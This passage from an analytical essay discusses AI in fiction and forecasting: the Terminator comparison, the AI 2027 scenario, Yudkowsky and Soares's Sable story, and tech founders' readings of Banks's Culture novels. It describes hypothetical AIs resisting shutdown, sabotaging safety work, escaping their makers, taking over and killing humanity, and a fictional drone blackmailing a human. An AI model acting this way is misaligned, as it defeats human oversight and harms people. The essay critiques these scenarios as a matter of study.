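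Nobody in this argument had good evidence about how the pictures affect people. Air Mail's *The View from Here*, a 2026 article about Russell, offers a third guess, that Hollywood may have lulled the public into thinking of runaway AI as only fiction. The surveys of public opinion can't distinguish between these three possible effects.

### "AI risk is like Terminator"

In *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not*, a March 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the pseudonymous writer skluug (2022) reduced the case for worrying about AI to two claims: people may eventually build AI more powerful than themselves, and it may not share their goals. Skluug argued that *The Terminator* rests on the same two claims, so safety advocates who deny the resemblance and then describe machines wiping out humanity are bound to confuse their listeners.

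The post's strongest points are about what happens in the films. The journalist Kelsey Piper had said on a podcast that the comparison damaged the cause, because in such fiction robots "develop a deep loathing for humanity". skluug points out that Skynet attacks because it sees people as a threat, the motive safety researchers worry about. skluug also corrects a Vox article in which Dylan Matthews wrote that people build Skynet on purpose to slaughter other people. A commenter, evidently Matthews, admits beneath the post to not having seen the film in a while.

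skluug overreaches in calling the plot a case of instrumental convergence, because Cameron never tells the audience what further goal Skynet wants to survive for. Colossus, which takes power in order to prevent war, would have been a better example, though many fewer people have seen it.

The resemblance depends on which part of the films a person has in mind:

| Feature | In the first two films | In the safety researchers' worry |
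|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Officials trust Skynet with the country's defenses and can't take them back | Central |
| Resistance to shutdown | Skynet attacks when its operators try to turn it off | Central, because an AI with almost any goal has a reason to stay on |
| Source of power | The government hands over the missiles | An AI might get power by outwitting people |
| Hatred | None, though people often remember some | None |
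| Humanoid soldiers | They fill most of the screen time | Unnecessary |
| Time travel | It drives the plot | None |
| Human victory | The resistance is winning by 2029 | Very unlikely against a superintelligence |

skluug concedes the time travel and the fair fight. There would be no movie if people stood no chance, so on that point the real worry is "worse than Terminator".

The post also argues for using fiction to win support. It quotes the philosopher Toby Ord on efforts to detect dangerous asteroids. Publicity from a comet's collision with Jupiter, and from the films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* that followed, helped those efforts win lasting support from both American parties. Ord did not expect this success to carry over easily to other risks. Astronomers had watched the comet hit Jupiter, so the films dramatized something that everyone already knew could happen. Advocates worried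 about AI takeover in 2022 had no comparable event to cite.

skluug's conclusion slips back into the fallacy. It explains the popularity of stories about murderous AI by the fact that AI might really turn on people. That would make the stories evidence, like the novelist with a slight feel for the truth. But vampires are popular too, and audiences enjoy a rebellion whether or not one is coming.

Commenters on the forum mostly attacked the advice. Some said that engineers and officials, who matter most, might conclude that the speaker had got the whole idea from a film. Others said that the films teach the wrong lesson about safety because they present the danger as androids that people beat with guns. One commenter who had explained AI risk to people disagreed, saying that listeners easily set aside the time travel and took the rest more seriously. Another proposed testing the different messages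 on real audiences, which would have settled the matter better than further argument. Later, skluug accepted that it had been too idealistic to call the usual denial "fundamentally dishonest", because how much one thing is "like" another is partly a matter of taste.

### Scenarios by safety researchers

By 2025 some of the people who distrusted stories about AI were writing them. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) narrates the arrival of superintelligence month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and three others wrote the content, and Scott Alexander, a popular blogger, rewrote it. AI Futures Project's *About Us* credits Alexander with "the fun parts". The group gives its goal as "predictive accuracy". A newspaper column, The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), called the result "rigorously researched science fiction", which is a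 fair description.

In the story, a company called OpenBrain automates its own research, and China steals one of its models. When staff find signs that the newest AI is sabotaging safety work, a committee votes on whether to slow down. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the company switches to a safer design and humanity survives. In the other, people still formally approve decisions in 2030, but the AIs run everything in practice, much as Asimov's Machines did. The AIs then kill almost everyone with a biological weapon.

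Eli Lifland, one of the four, explained the method in *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP. The group wanted to include as much detail as it could while keeping the story plausible. It chose the outcomes it thought most likely on the big questions, such as whether the AI would share human goals, but knew that many of the details were improbable. Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance to the specific goals that the AI ends up with.

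He also described a problem with writing such a scenario by choosing the most likely event at every step. If something extraordinary has a 3 percent chance of happening each month, the writer will leave it out every time, because in any one month it probably won't happen. Yet over two years there is about a 52 percent chance that it happens at least once. The finished scenario is therefore likely to be calmer than reality, and Lifland thinks that *AI 2027* may have had too few wild events. This is compatible with Bostrom's warning against choosing events because they are exciting, since Lifland wants writers to include about as many surprises as the probabilities imply, whether or not they suit the plot.

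Yudkowsky's complaints apply only partly to *AI 2027*. The website includes separate forecasts with ranges of dates, which novels lack, and Alexander's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, says these lift it above a "cool story". AI Futures Project also ran a tabletop game over 30 times, with players acting as governments and companies. It reports that the AI sometimes obeys its makers and sometimes doesn't, and that a few games end in world war. These results are a rough substitute for the probability distribution that Yudkowsky found missing from fiction, although the players are also imagining events and may enjoy a crisis. The group offered $2,500 for good rival scenarios. It later helped with *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, in which three American companies race at once.

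Readers of *AI 2027* can still remember the biological weapon and forget how uncertain the forecasts are. Even the title misled people. In November 2025 the authors added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year for AI that matches people at mental work, and that their median estimates had been somewhat later.

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls *AI 2027* "a work of fiction, not a work of science". He cites an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which people read about an outspoken woman named Linda. Most rated her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Marcus thinks the vivid detail in *AI 2027* misleads readers in the same way.

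Marcus's own arithmetic is much weaker. He supposes that the dark ending needs eight things to go a certain way, gives each a 5 percent chance, and multiplies them to get about 4 in 100 billion. For simplicity, he assumes that the eight are independent, but they are not, because an AI that can do excellent research would make several of the later steps much easier. If the first step has a 5 percent chance and each of the other seven has an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the result is about 1 percent, more than 250 million times higher. Neither figure is a serious estimate, but the difference shows how much his conclusion depends on assuming independence. He also calculated the probability of only one exact route to disaster.

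Marcus's better argument is that frightening stories about imminent superintelligence help AI companies raise money and encourage hawks in Washington and Beijing, so they may speed up the race they are meant to slow. He doesn't measure this effect, but it would be hard to rule out.

Critics can at least check a dated scenario against events. In *AI 2027*, the stock market rises 30 percent in 2026 and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington. Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario in 2021, covering the years to 2026. *AI 2027* says that he got many things wrong but foresaw $100 million training runs and American limits on chip exports. It lists his successes but not his mistakes, so it is a poor guide to his accuracy, but anybody can check the 2021 scenario for themselves. Readers can't test *The Terminator* this way, because Cameron never offered it as a forecast.

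Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put a story in the middle of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the story, an AI called Sable escapes from the company that made it and destroys humanity. They present this as one of many ways it could happen, and argue separately that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would almost certainly kill everyone. They compare the situation to a game against a far stronger chess program, in which a spectator can predict the winner without predicting the moves. If they are right, it doesn't matter that Sable's exact route is unlikely. But their critics dispute the claim that nearly all routes end the same way, and a single invented route can't support it.

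## 2014 to 2026: founders name the Culture as the future they want

Several people who run AI companies have named a fictional future they would like to see come true, usually the Culture. Educating Silicon's blog post *My AI reading list* (2025) calls Banks's series by far the most common answer to the question of what a good future with AI looks like. The blogger gives no count for this, but says more frankly than most founders that in the Culture "AIs make the big calls" and people are in some senses disempowered, though life is still pretty great.

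The founders' remarks are mostly a sentence or two long. Some founders cite the novels for life without work, some for a kind of politics, and some just for a good name. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built an argument on one of the novels, so there is much more to check in his citation.

### Musk's ships, politics and jobs

In 2015 SpaceX began trying to land rocket boosters on floating platforms. Musk named two of them *Just Read the Instructions* and *Of Course I Still Love You*, after sentient spacecraft in Banks's books, as Vice's *Why Are Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg Reading Utopian Sci-Fi?* points out. In the novels the ships choose their own names, often as a joke. The platforms' names show that Musk enjoys Banks's humor, but not whether he would let a machine make decisions for him. In an early post about the series he praised its picture of a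 semi-utopian future and hoped that it wasn't too optimistic about AI.

Musk also borrowed Banks's idea of a "neural lace", a mesh in the brain that connects a person to computers. At a conference in 2016, he argued that people would need something similar to keep up with AI, and he went on to co-found Neuralink, which makes brain implants. He was citing Banks on how people might live alongside AI, but he hoped the device would do more than it does in the novels, where characters with a lace are still no match for the Minds.

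The name of xAI's Colossus data center is much weaker evidence of what Musk has read, because its source is undocumented.

In June 2018, in his best-known statement about Banks, Musk called himself "a utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks" (quoted in Carroll, *Elon Musk Just Doesn’t Understand the Sci-Fi Visions of Iain M. Banks*). In related posts, he called socialism versus capitalism the wrong question, said what mattered was avoiding monopolies that restrict people's freedom, and supported direct democracy. A Guardian critic promptly asked whether he had read Banks's books. The anarchist writer Gillis (2018), in *Is Elon Musk an Anarchist?*, noted that Musk was in a labor dispute at the time.

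These posts are about power relations between bosses and workers, monopolies and customers, and voters and politicians. They hardly mention AI. But direct democracy means citizens decide public questions themselves, whereas the Culture leaves most of its biggest decisions to machines. Someone who wanted both would have to explain which questions citizens would still decide.

In November 2023, when Rishi Sunak asked him about jobs during a talk at Lancaster House in London, Musk recommended the Culture novels as a picture of life in which nobody needs a job. The Spectator's *The banality of Elon’s chat with Rishi* (2023) describes the two men treating science fiction as a useful guide to the future. They said that AI might keep people company, make everyone redundant or chase them up the stairs. The reviewer found the talk essentially banal because everyone had been having the same conversation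 all year.

The change of subject matters more because Musk told The Economist in 2026 that he thought it unlikely people would still be in control in ten years. In 2018 he could use Banks's name for a political mood, and in 2023 for a life of leisure, without discussing the Minds. But anyone who expects machines to take control and also recommends the Culture is implicitly recommending a particular kind of machine control. A useful follow-up would be to ask Musk what would make real AIs behave as well as Banks's.

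### Zuckerberg, Bezos and Altman

In 2015 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, included *The Player of Games*, the second Culture novel, in his public reading challenge. Vice remarked early on that beneath the optimistic surface of Banks's fiction "lies a society run by artificial intelligence". Zuckerberg's choice recommended the novel to other readers, but it doesn't show whether he found its society appealing, alarming or just interesting.

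Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, told the technology site GeekWire in 2018 that the Culture series was one of his absolute favorites, according to the online magazine Blood Knife. He said that "there's a utopian element to it that I find very attractive", and that people had a lot of work to do before they reached that level of technology. He presented the gap as technological, but the Culture also has no money, so reaching it would take a change in who owns things, which better machines would not bring about by themselves. Amazon was planning a television series based on the novels that year, so he also had a commercial reason to praise them.

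Writers who discuss founders and science fiction often mention Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, alongside founders who cite the Culture. His best-known reference, however, is to the 2013 film *Her*, in which a man falls in love with an AI. He posted the single word "her" in May 2024, as OpenAI demonstrated a new voice assistant. The AI in that film is a companion and governs nobody. Counting Altman among the Culture's admirers would require a quotation in which he says so, because running an AI company and talking about abundance are not enough evidence.

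### Hassabis and the order of problems

Demis Hassabis has called the Culture the best picture of a future after AGI. The remark commits him to more than Bezos's does, because Hassabis is describing where his own work may lead. But it is brief, and his longer statements, in which he describes the future without relying on Banks, give a better idea of which parts he wants.

In 2025 he discussed that future on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Demis Hassabis*). In the good outcome he described, AI helps people cure all diseases, solve energy and scarcity problems, and travel to the stars. He expected AI to have about ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, and wanted economists and philosophers to start working on how society should respond. One of his suggestions was "universal basic provision", under which everybody would share in the higher productivity,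 perhaps through services. People who wanted more could still earn it with rare skills, so the proposal offers much less than the Culture, where nobody has to earn anything.

When Fridman then asked about politics, Hassabis agreed that people would probably need new governance structures and institutions, but said "the number one thing, first of all is to create more abundance of resources" and then decide how to distribute them. He is right that people can't share out what they don't have, but whoever builds and owns the machines will gain a strong position while everyone waits for the abundance. Banks didn't have to address this problem, since his novels begin long after the Culture has solved it.

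Hassabis was still asking these questions a year later. In a July 2026 post quoted by the blogger Reece (2026), he asked what economic models would help everyone thrive in a "post-scarcity world", one with enough for everybody, and what values people would want to live by. Anyone who had adopted the Culture as a plan would already have answers, since the Culture has no money and its Minds run production. Hassabis seems to share the Culture's goal of abundance but leave open how society would be governed.

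At an event described by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he also traced the habit to his teens, joking that he had read too much science fiction. He described a future that was close, with people "standing in the foothills of the singularity", but most of his practical advice concerned the present. He worried about a race to the bottom among the leading laboratories and called for regulation that could keep up with them.

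### Amodei's argument from *The Player of Games*

The longest of these citations is in Dario Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which describes what the world could look like five to ten years after powerful AI arrives if everything goes right. Most of the essay is about curing diseases, reducing poverty and strengthening democracy. Early on, Amodei says he wants to avoid a "sci-fi" tone because it makes claims seem unreal and brings in unstated assumptions about what kind of future is desirable. Near the end he cites Banks anyway, and admits in a footnote that he is breaking his own rule. He writes there that science fiction is one of the few sources of expansive thought experiments about the future.

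While writing, Amodei was puzzled that his vision seemed both radical and obvious, as if many different attempts to imagine a good world would end up in roughly the same place. He uses *The Player of Games* to explain this. In the novel, a man from the Culture travels to a cruel, militaristic empire that chooses its leaders through a game so complicated that people's strategies reflect their political outlook. The visitor beats the emperor, and Amodei takes this to show that the Culture's values are a winning strategy even in a contest designed by a society that believes in ruthless competition. He finds the same thesis in a post by Scott Alexander, the blogger who later rewrote *AI 2027*.

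Amodei then explains why such values would win. He calls them "the sum of a million small decisions that have clear moral force", which tend to bring everyone onto the same side. Most people agree that children shouldn't die of preventable diseases, which makes it easy to argue that everyone's children deserve the same protection, and then that people should work together to provide it. Most people also think that those who attack others needlessly should be punished, which leads easily to wanting consistent punishments. And people want to run their own lives. He argues that these intuitions, followed far enough, lead to the rule of law, democracy and Enlightenment values. Destructive impulses don't accumulate in this way, because they set people against each other. He sees the result as a statistical tendency in history that AI could speed up, though he allows that it may not be inevitable.

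The game adds no support, because Banks chose the winner, and another novelist could have let the emperor win by playing ruthlessly. But the argument about small decisions doesn't depend on the novel, so it deserves a separate answer.

Amodei's argument is weakest where it moves from agreeing to acting. A father may accept each small step of the argument and sincerely believe that every child deserves treatment, yet still spend his savings on a slightly better school for his own daughter instead of on other children's treatment. Much of politics consists of disputes among people who share the same basic intuitions but disagree about who should pay. Amodei could fairly reply that over a century or two such people have built public hospitals and vaccination programs, which is much better evidence than the novel.

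Amodei also uses "winning" in a different sense from the novel. The player in the novel defeats an opponent who is trying to beat him, while in Amodei's explanation people come to agree with the values. A country can have the better argument and still lose the war. Amodei acknowledges this risk earlier in the essay, where he sees "no strong reason to believe" that AI will favor democracy and peace, and fears that it will help autocrats with propaganda and surveillance. He thinks liberal democracy may not even be likely to triumph without great effort. He therefore wants a coalition of democracies to secure the supply of chips, slow down its adversaries and achieve military superiority.

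Someone who fully trusted the lesson of the game would have less need for that superiority. Amodei can hold both views if good values prevail only slowly and on average. But a tendency that works over centuries offers little protection during the five to ten years he is writing about, so his plan relies mostly on the coalition.

Amodei's passage on Banks does not mention the Minds. It describes the Culture as a society "based on principles not unlike those I've laid out here", which is defensible as a statement about kindness, fairness and freedom. But a reader who knew the Culture only from this passage would picture a liberal democracy with advanced medicine, and would think that the player's values had won by themselves. In fact, Special Circumstances, the Culture's covert service, sent him to the empire as part of a plan to bring it down.

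The rest of the essay suggests that Amodei wanted something different from rule by Minds, at least in 2024. He defines powerful AI as a system that can take on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks and work on them by itself "in the way a smart employee would", asking for clarification when it needs to. In Bostrom's terms this is closer to a genie than to a sovereign, even with millions of copies. Amodei says he is not suggesting that AI should literally replace judges. He imagines it working alongside them, checking for bias and monitoring violations of people's rights.

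The section on work comes closer to the Culture. Amodei expects that AI will eventually be so cheap and capable that the present economy will no longer make sense. He suggests several replacements, including one in which AI systems distribute resources to people according to what the systems judge worth rewarding, with that judgment ultimately derived from human values. He offers this as speculation and warns that every option has many possible problems. Machines that decide what each person receives would have a great deal of authority, even if parliaments and elections continued.

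Amodei took his title from Richard Brautigan's poem "All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace" and dropped the words "All Watched Over by", perhaps only for brevity. Neither the title nor the passage on Banks raises the question of who would be in charge in the good future, so a reader who wants to know has to check each of his proposals.

### Star Trek, Terminator and other warnings

The people who cite the Culture also warn about AI, often by citing other stories. Musk has said he wants a *Star Trek* future and wants to avoid a *Terminator* one. He has also praised Banks and presented the Culture as a goal, but the Culture and *Star Trek* differ in who gives the orders. In *Star Trek*, people command the starships, and the ship's computer answers questions and carries out orders, so it is mostly a genie. In the Culture, the ship is usually a Mind, and the people aboard are closer to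 passengers.

The pair also leaves out machines that keep people alive and rule them, as Colossus and the Minds do. The Minds also want people to be happy. A person would mainly have to decide whether that is good enough before choosing the Culture.

Hassabis relies less on a particular film. When TIME asked him about the worst case in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (2025), he answered that science fiction had covered it a lot. That is true of robot wars, but if Bostrom is right about good-story bias, it is much less true of dull disasters, which an audience used to films would be slow to recognize.

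Hassabis was more careful when Fridman asked him for the probability that civilization destroys itself. He declined to give a number because he thought any number would imply a precision that nobody has, but he called the risk "definitely non-zero" and probably not negligible. He wanted perhaps ten times as much research into defining and reducing it, and hoped that countries would complete the last steps toward AGI together, in something like CERN, the European physics laboratory. He used science fiction to describe the kind of danger he meant, but left it to research to estimate how large the danger is.

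The danger Amodei describes most vividly in *Machines of Loving Grace* is AI-powered authoritarianism, which he calls "too terrible to contemplate". Skynet and Colossus don't illustrate it well, because he fears governments that control their AI, and in both stories the government loses control of the machine.

### What AI researchers read

It is harder to find out what AI researchers read than what executives read, because executives give interviews. Dillon (2022), in *Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you*, summarizes a study she conducted with Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard. They interviewed twenty practicing AI researchers in the United Kingdom about their leisure reading and combined the answers with existing evidence. The resulting paper, *What AI researchers read*, describes itself as a pilot study and groups the influence of literature under six headings: research focus,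 choice of career, the formation of communities, communication with the public, ethical thinking, and models of how society might change.

Banks comes up under two of these. When the researchers talked about the futures their work could lead to, their models included the Culture novels and Kim Stanley Robinson's novels about settling Mars. They also mentioned the lives of the Bloomsbury group, the English writers and artists of the early twentieth century, as an example of how people might live without jobs.

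The other mention is of a major British AI research center that had named two communal areas after Asimov and Banks. One researcher there told the interviewers that she took the names as a signal that it was important to read both writers. Her answer suggests that such names can affect the people who work there, whatever the institution meant by them. Dillon adds that shared reading can exclude people as well as bring them together, particularly since the stories in circulation seemed to be mostly by white British and American men.

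The other answers describe more varied influences than the usual account of engineers building what they read about as children. One person traced a career in robotics to Asimov's stories and the example of Susan Calvin. A team working on networks already had its research ideas when it read William Gibson's *Neuromancer*, which only made the team think about a cooler interface. A researcher studying computers and emotion said Agatha Christie had improved her understanding of human behavior. Dillon thinks direct influence, in which a story supplies an invention, is very rare. Arthur C. Clarke, for example, proposed the communications satellite in a 1945 letter to a technical magazine, though he is famous for inventing it in his fiction.

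Twenty interviews can show that some researchers think about the Culture when they imagine the future, but not how many do. Suppose five of the twenty had named Banks. Even if the interviewers had picked their subjects at random, the true share among British researchers could be anywhere from about a tenth to about a half. The study also took place in Banks's own country, where he may well be better known than in California or Beijing. The researchers were describing their influences from memory, and someone who read Asimov because they already wanted to build robots may remember, years later, that Asimov gave them the idea.

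Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard call for larger studies, and one about the Culture would be fairly easy to design. Interviewers could ask researchers at several laboratories to describe a good future with AI before mentioning any novel, and then ask what they had read. If Banks's readers were much more willing to let machines govern than colleagues who hadn't read him, that would be a reason to look further. It wouldn't show whether the novels had persuaded them or had attracted people who already felt that way.

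## Whether the founders misread the Culture novels, 2008 to 2026

Critics have said since at least 2018 that Elon Musk misunderstands Iain M. Banks, but they disagree about what he has missed, and several of them also make mistakes about the novels. Banks left good evidence for checking both Musk's reading and theirs. *A Few Notes on the Culture* (1994), an essay that the novelist Ken MacLeod posted to an online discussion group at Banks's request, explains how the invented society works. In 2010 Banks answered questions by email from Jude Roberts, who was writing a PhD on the Culture, and Strange Horizons later published the exchange.

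### Votes, Minds and the right to leave

Banks writes in the essay that anyone in the Culture may call a vote on any subject, and that every citizen has one vote. When a question concerns only part of a habitat, any human or machine with a reasonable claim to be affected by the result may vote. This resembles the direct democracy Musk endorsed in 2018, so on that point he was closer to Banks than a reader who knows only about the Minds would expect.

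Machines usually carry out what the voters decide. Most of the Culture's people live on Orbitals, ring-shaped artificial worlds about three million kilometers across. Each has a controlling AI at its center, called the Hub, which is often a Mind. The Hub runs, or helps to run, the transport, factories and communications. People who hold public office, generally on a rota, act as go-betweens and decide very little.

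Suppose the residents of an Orbital vote on whether to flood a valley to make a lake. The Hub would predict the lake's effect on wildlife, create the lake if they voted yes, and later report how it had turned out. The residents would have made the decision, but nearly everything they knew about it would have come from the Hub. According to the encyclopedia article *The Culture*, characters in many of the novels wonder how far the Minds' dominance goes and whether the voting is partly a sham.

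Voters have less say on a starship. Banks writes that "even the most arrogant craft at least pretend to listen" when their guests suggest a detour to see a supernova. He told Roberts that a Culture ship, unlike those in *Star Trek*, was not there for people to command, because the Mind was what really mattered.

But some votes have enormous consequences. Before the Culture went to war with the Idirans, a fanatically religious civilization, its ships and habitats voted separately on whether to fight. The minority declared itself neutral and left, which few real countries would let a region do in a war. Many of its members never came back, and at the time of the novels the breakaway group still has millions of ships and hundreds of Orbitals.

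Individuals can leave too, but they lose access to the Culture's technology. Contact, the branch that deals with other civilizations, supervises their arrival elsewhere so that they don't start with too great an advantage over the locals. If someone leaves to become the god of a backward planet, Contact can follow and stop them from doing harm.

The Culture has no laws, only manners. A murderer is offered treatment and gets a "slap-drone", a machine that follows them for life to make sure they never kill again. The Culture has no money either. Machines too simple to be conscious do the dull work, and people work only as a hobby. Banks says in the essay that he believes a planned economy can be more productive and morally better than a market. He thought real planned economies had lacked the "continual, intimate and decisive participation" of ordinary citizens.

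In the Culture, people and Minds share power. People have the formal power to decide and are free in practice to leave, while the Minds have most of the knowledge and nearly all the means of getting anything done.

### Special Circumstances

Banks invented the Culture in the 1970s while preparing to write *Use of Weapons*. Its hero, Zakalwe, is extremely good at fighting, and Banks wanted him on the side of the good guys. So he gave Zakalwe an employer "basically on the side of the angels" that would use people like him for dirty but justified work. The Culture's secret operations were therefore part of the idea from the start.

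Special Circumstances is the part of Contact that does this work. In *Use of Weapons*, one of its agents, Diziet Sma, tells Zakalwe that the organization operates where the ordinary rules of right and wrong break down. He says this might sound like an excuse for bad behavior. She agrees that it may be only an excuse, but says "at least we need an excuse", and points out that many people need none.

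The secrecy also limits what citizens can vote on. Anyone may propose a ballot on an operation, but they have to know it exists first.

*Look to Windward* (2000) describes the aftermath of a civil war that the Culture helped cause. Contact disapproved of the caste system of a species called the Chelgrians and secretly helped create a movement for equality among them. Billions died in the war that followed, and the Culture admitted what it had done. Roberts asked Banks whether this showed a fundamental flaw in the Culture's habit of using statistics to justify its interference. Banks replied that nobody gets it right every time, and that the Culture adds the lesson to its statistics, which makes later interventions safer.

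That is a fair answer about forecasting, but any government could say the same after a war it had started. The Minds that judge whether interference works belong to the civilization that interferes, and the Chelgrians had no say before the war.

### How the Minds steer Gurgeh

In *The Player of Games* (1988), the Culture uses the same methods on one of its own citizens, Jernau Gurgeh, who is among its best game players and is bored with success. Special Circumstances asks whether he would make a long journey but will not explain why unless he agrees. While he hesitates, Mawhrin-Skel, a drone supposedly expelled from Special Circumstances for its unstable personality, persuades him to cheat in a match so that he can win it more perfectly than anyone ever has. The attempt fails, but the drone has recorded it and threatens to expose him unless he accepts the mission and gets the drone reinstated.

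Gurgeh travels for two years to the Empire of Azad, which chooses its officials and its emperor through a tournament of a very complex game. Another drone, Flere-Imsaho, goes with him. Some opponents gang up on him, and in one game he and his opponent bet that the loser will be castrated, but he keeps winning and eventually faces the emperor. They play in a castle on a planet that a wall of fire regularly sweeps across. When the emperor is about to lose, his men wreck the castle's fire defenses and he tries to kill Gurgeh. Flere-Imsaho deflects the shot, which kills the emperor, and later refuses to say whether that was a coincidence.

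The drone then tells Gurgeh that he was part of a plan to overthrow the empire, which has since collapsed without further help. At the very end, the reader learns, though Gurgeh never does, that Flere-Imsaho is the narrator and had earlier disguised itself as Mawhrin-Skel, so the machine that protected him had also blackmailed him.

Gurgeh chose to cheat and agreed to travel, but a machine working for Special Circumstances had arranged the choices. Dario Amodei omits all of this when he summarizes *The Player of Games* and takes Gurgeh's victory to show that the Culture's values are a winning strategy.

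Amodei's reading has some support. Walter (2015) also finds in *The Player of Games* a powerful argument for peace as the ultimate strategy. By the end Gurgeh is playing "as the Culture", setting out his pieces without a hierarchy and spreading authority widely among them. But the novel also gives reasons to doubt this reading. The empire's people believe that the game measures fitness to rule. Gurgeh has studied it for only two years, yet he beats people who have studied it all their lives, and he realizes that this is because he has played so many other games. If general skill at games explains his success, then his success is poor evidence for anybody's values. Special Circumstances wanted to discredit the game in this way. The contest also ends with a gunshot that a drone deflects, so Gurgeh survives because of the Culture's better technology rather than his strategy.

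*Why the Culture Wins*, by the philosopher Heath (2017), begins with a comparison that resembles Amodei's idea that many visions of a good world end up in about the same place. A friend told Heath that in Thailand, dogs of any breed that people release into the streets revert within a couple of generations to the same universal dog. The Culture is supposed to be like that dog. But street dogs come to resemble each other because certain traits help them survive, whether or not the dogs are happier for it. Even if every society did turn into the Culture, someone would still have to argue that this was good.

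### Billionaires who admire a socialist's novels

The most common complaint is about Banks's politics. Grady's *The tech billionaires are missing the point of their favorite sci-fi series* (2025) contrasts his socialism with his admirers' actions. Jeff Bezos, for example, has remade the editorial section of The Washington Post to support "personal liberties and free markets". Carroll calls Musk a "bad fan", a critic's term for people who love a work for the wrong reasons, and recalls that Banks destroyed his passport to protest the invasion of Iraq. According to The Guardian's *The big idea* (2025), Banks could never understand why right-wing fans liked his novels. In Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Apes do Read Banks, Elon, they Just Don’t Understand Him* (2025), a teacher who has led discussions of *The Player of Games* at least ten times also says that people like Musk miss the politics.

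These critics are right about Banks, who described the Culture's people as "hippy commies with hyper-weapons". He told Roberts that he "pretty much" despised American libertarianism, and when he heard that some reviewers saw the Culture as a libertarian ideal, he asked which part of having no money or private property they had missed.

A reader doesn't have to share Banks's politics to understand his novels. According to The Economist's *To understand the tech lords, look to their libraries*, Bezos grew up on Isaac Asimov, *Star Trek* and Robert Heinlein's stories of rebellious lunar colonies. Nobody could live by the politics of all of these and Banks's novels too, so a person's taste in science fiction is weak evidence of what they believe.

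The founders also have defenders. *It's not Elon Musk with the misunderstanding here*, a post by the Adam Smith Institute, a British free-market think tank, argues that Musk and Bezos understand the matter better than a critic who had cited Banks's socialism against them. In *Why Elon Musk can never understand Iain M. Banks*, Walter (2026) grants that the Culture is the automated luxury Musk promises, but says Musk's class prevents him from seeing what else it is. That explanation is hard to test, because anything Musk said about the books could be taken as more evidence that he can't understand them.

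Musk's defenders could have found a better argument in Banks's essay. Banks thought that life in space would lead to "socialism within, anarchy without". People in a sealed habitat must cooperate because they depend on each other to stay alive. A government or company would also find a rebellious ship much harder to control than a rebellious town on a planet, which it can surround. He added that this would happen in the long run whatever economic system people started with. If he was right, a capitalist rocket company could begin the process as well as anyone.

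In the essay, though, the Culture's first ships and habitats banded together to stay independent of nation-states and "autonomous commercial concerns". A founder who accepted the theory would have to expect his settlers on Mars to stop taking his orders and then to stop recognizing his property.

Blood Knife goes too far in saying that the Culture actively seeks out and disempowers people like Bezos and Musk. Nobody could become a billionaire there, but the Culture in Banks's essay is gentler than that. It usually diverts its megalomaniacs into very complicated games, and a person can have a private starship, although most people think that wasteful.

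### Whether the novels excuse an elite

Boucher and McAvan think the founders read Banks too simply but are attracted to something that is in the books. The two scholars argue that the novels let readers imagine it is acceptable for a clever elite to manipulate everybody else as long as its intentions are good. They compare Special Circumstances to a "state of exception", the legal theorist Carl Schmitt's term for a ruler's suspension of the normal rules in an emergency. Gurgeh's treatment and Banks's account of how he came to invent the Culture both support their argument.

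Their evidence is often weaker than their argument. For example, they write that the emperor of Azad is killed by "his own Grand Marshall", whom the machines have tricked into shooting at Gurgeh. In the novel, the emperor fires the shot himself. The mistake makes the machines look more devious than they are in that scene, because nobody has to trick the emperor into trying to kill Gurgeh, who is beating him in their game.

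They also quote Banks as saying that humans and drones "have a status somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites", as though he were describing everyone in the Culture. In the full sentence, Banks first says that humans and drones are unnecessary for running the starships, but the quotation replaces this qualification with an ellipsis. Most of the Culture's people don't live on starships, and the drones are themselves AIs, so the sentence doesn't contrast people with machines. The line still has some relevance beyond starships, because an Orbital may not need its residents either, although they do have a vote.

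Boucher and McAvan write that Amodei thinks the Culture's values win because the Culture uses AI to "short-circuit competition and violence". Amodei's essay gives a different reason, that these values add up from many small decisions that people find hard to argue against. He mentions AI only afterward, as a way to reach the same outcome faster. The difference is important to their case because they attribute the victory to machines, while he attributes it to people persuading each other.

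Contrary to the founders' claim, Special Circumstances also does not aim to push other societies backward technologically. Banks writes that Contact's preferred methods should help civilizations develop their own potential without turning them into miniature versions of the Culture. One could doubt that Contact lives up to this, but the Chelgrians' war is a case of forced progress that went wrong, not of a society being pushed backward.

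Their boldest claim is that Musk sees himself as a superior mind manipulating both the AIs and the president. They infer this from the name of his family office, Excession, which refers to a mysterious and superior object in the novel, but the name of an office cannot support that conclusion. They also say that subtle irony keeps the novels from passing final judgment on the Culture. But when Roberts asked Banks how far his writing endorsed the Culture's point of view, Banks answered, "Probably too much", and then "La Culture: c'est moi".

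The literary critic Alan Jacobs made a similar case against Special Circumstances much earlier, with better evidence from the books. "The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks" (*The New Atlantis*, 2009) calls the Culture liberalism "writ not just large but as large as possible". Its citizens can have whatever they want, be whatever they like and believe almost anything, but the Culture expects other societies to become more like it and sometimes forces them to. Jacobs compares its foreign policy to George W. Bush's, although Banks detested Bush. He also notes that the Minds designed the Culture's language to shape how its speakers think. A drone notices Gurgeh's personality changing when he speaks almost nothing but the empire's language.

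Jacobs writes that all power remains with the Minds, but he doesn't mention the votes that Banks describes in an essay Jacobs quotes. He could have argued that those votes mean little.

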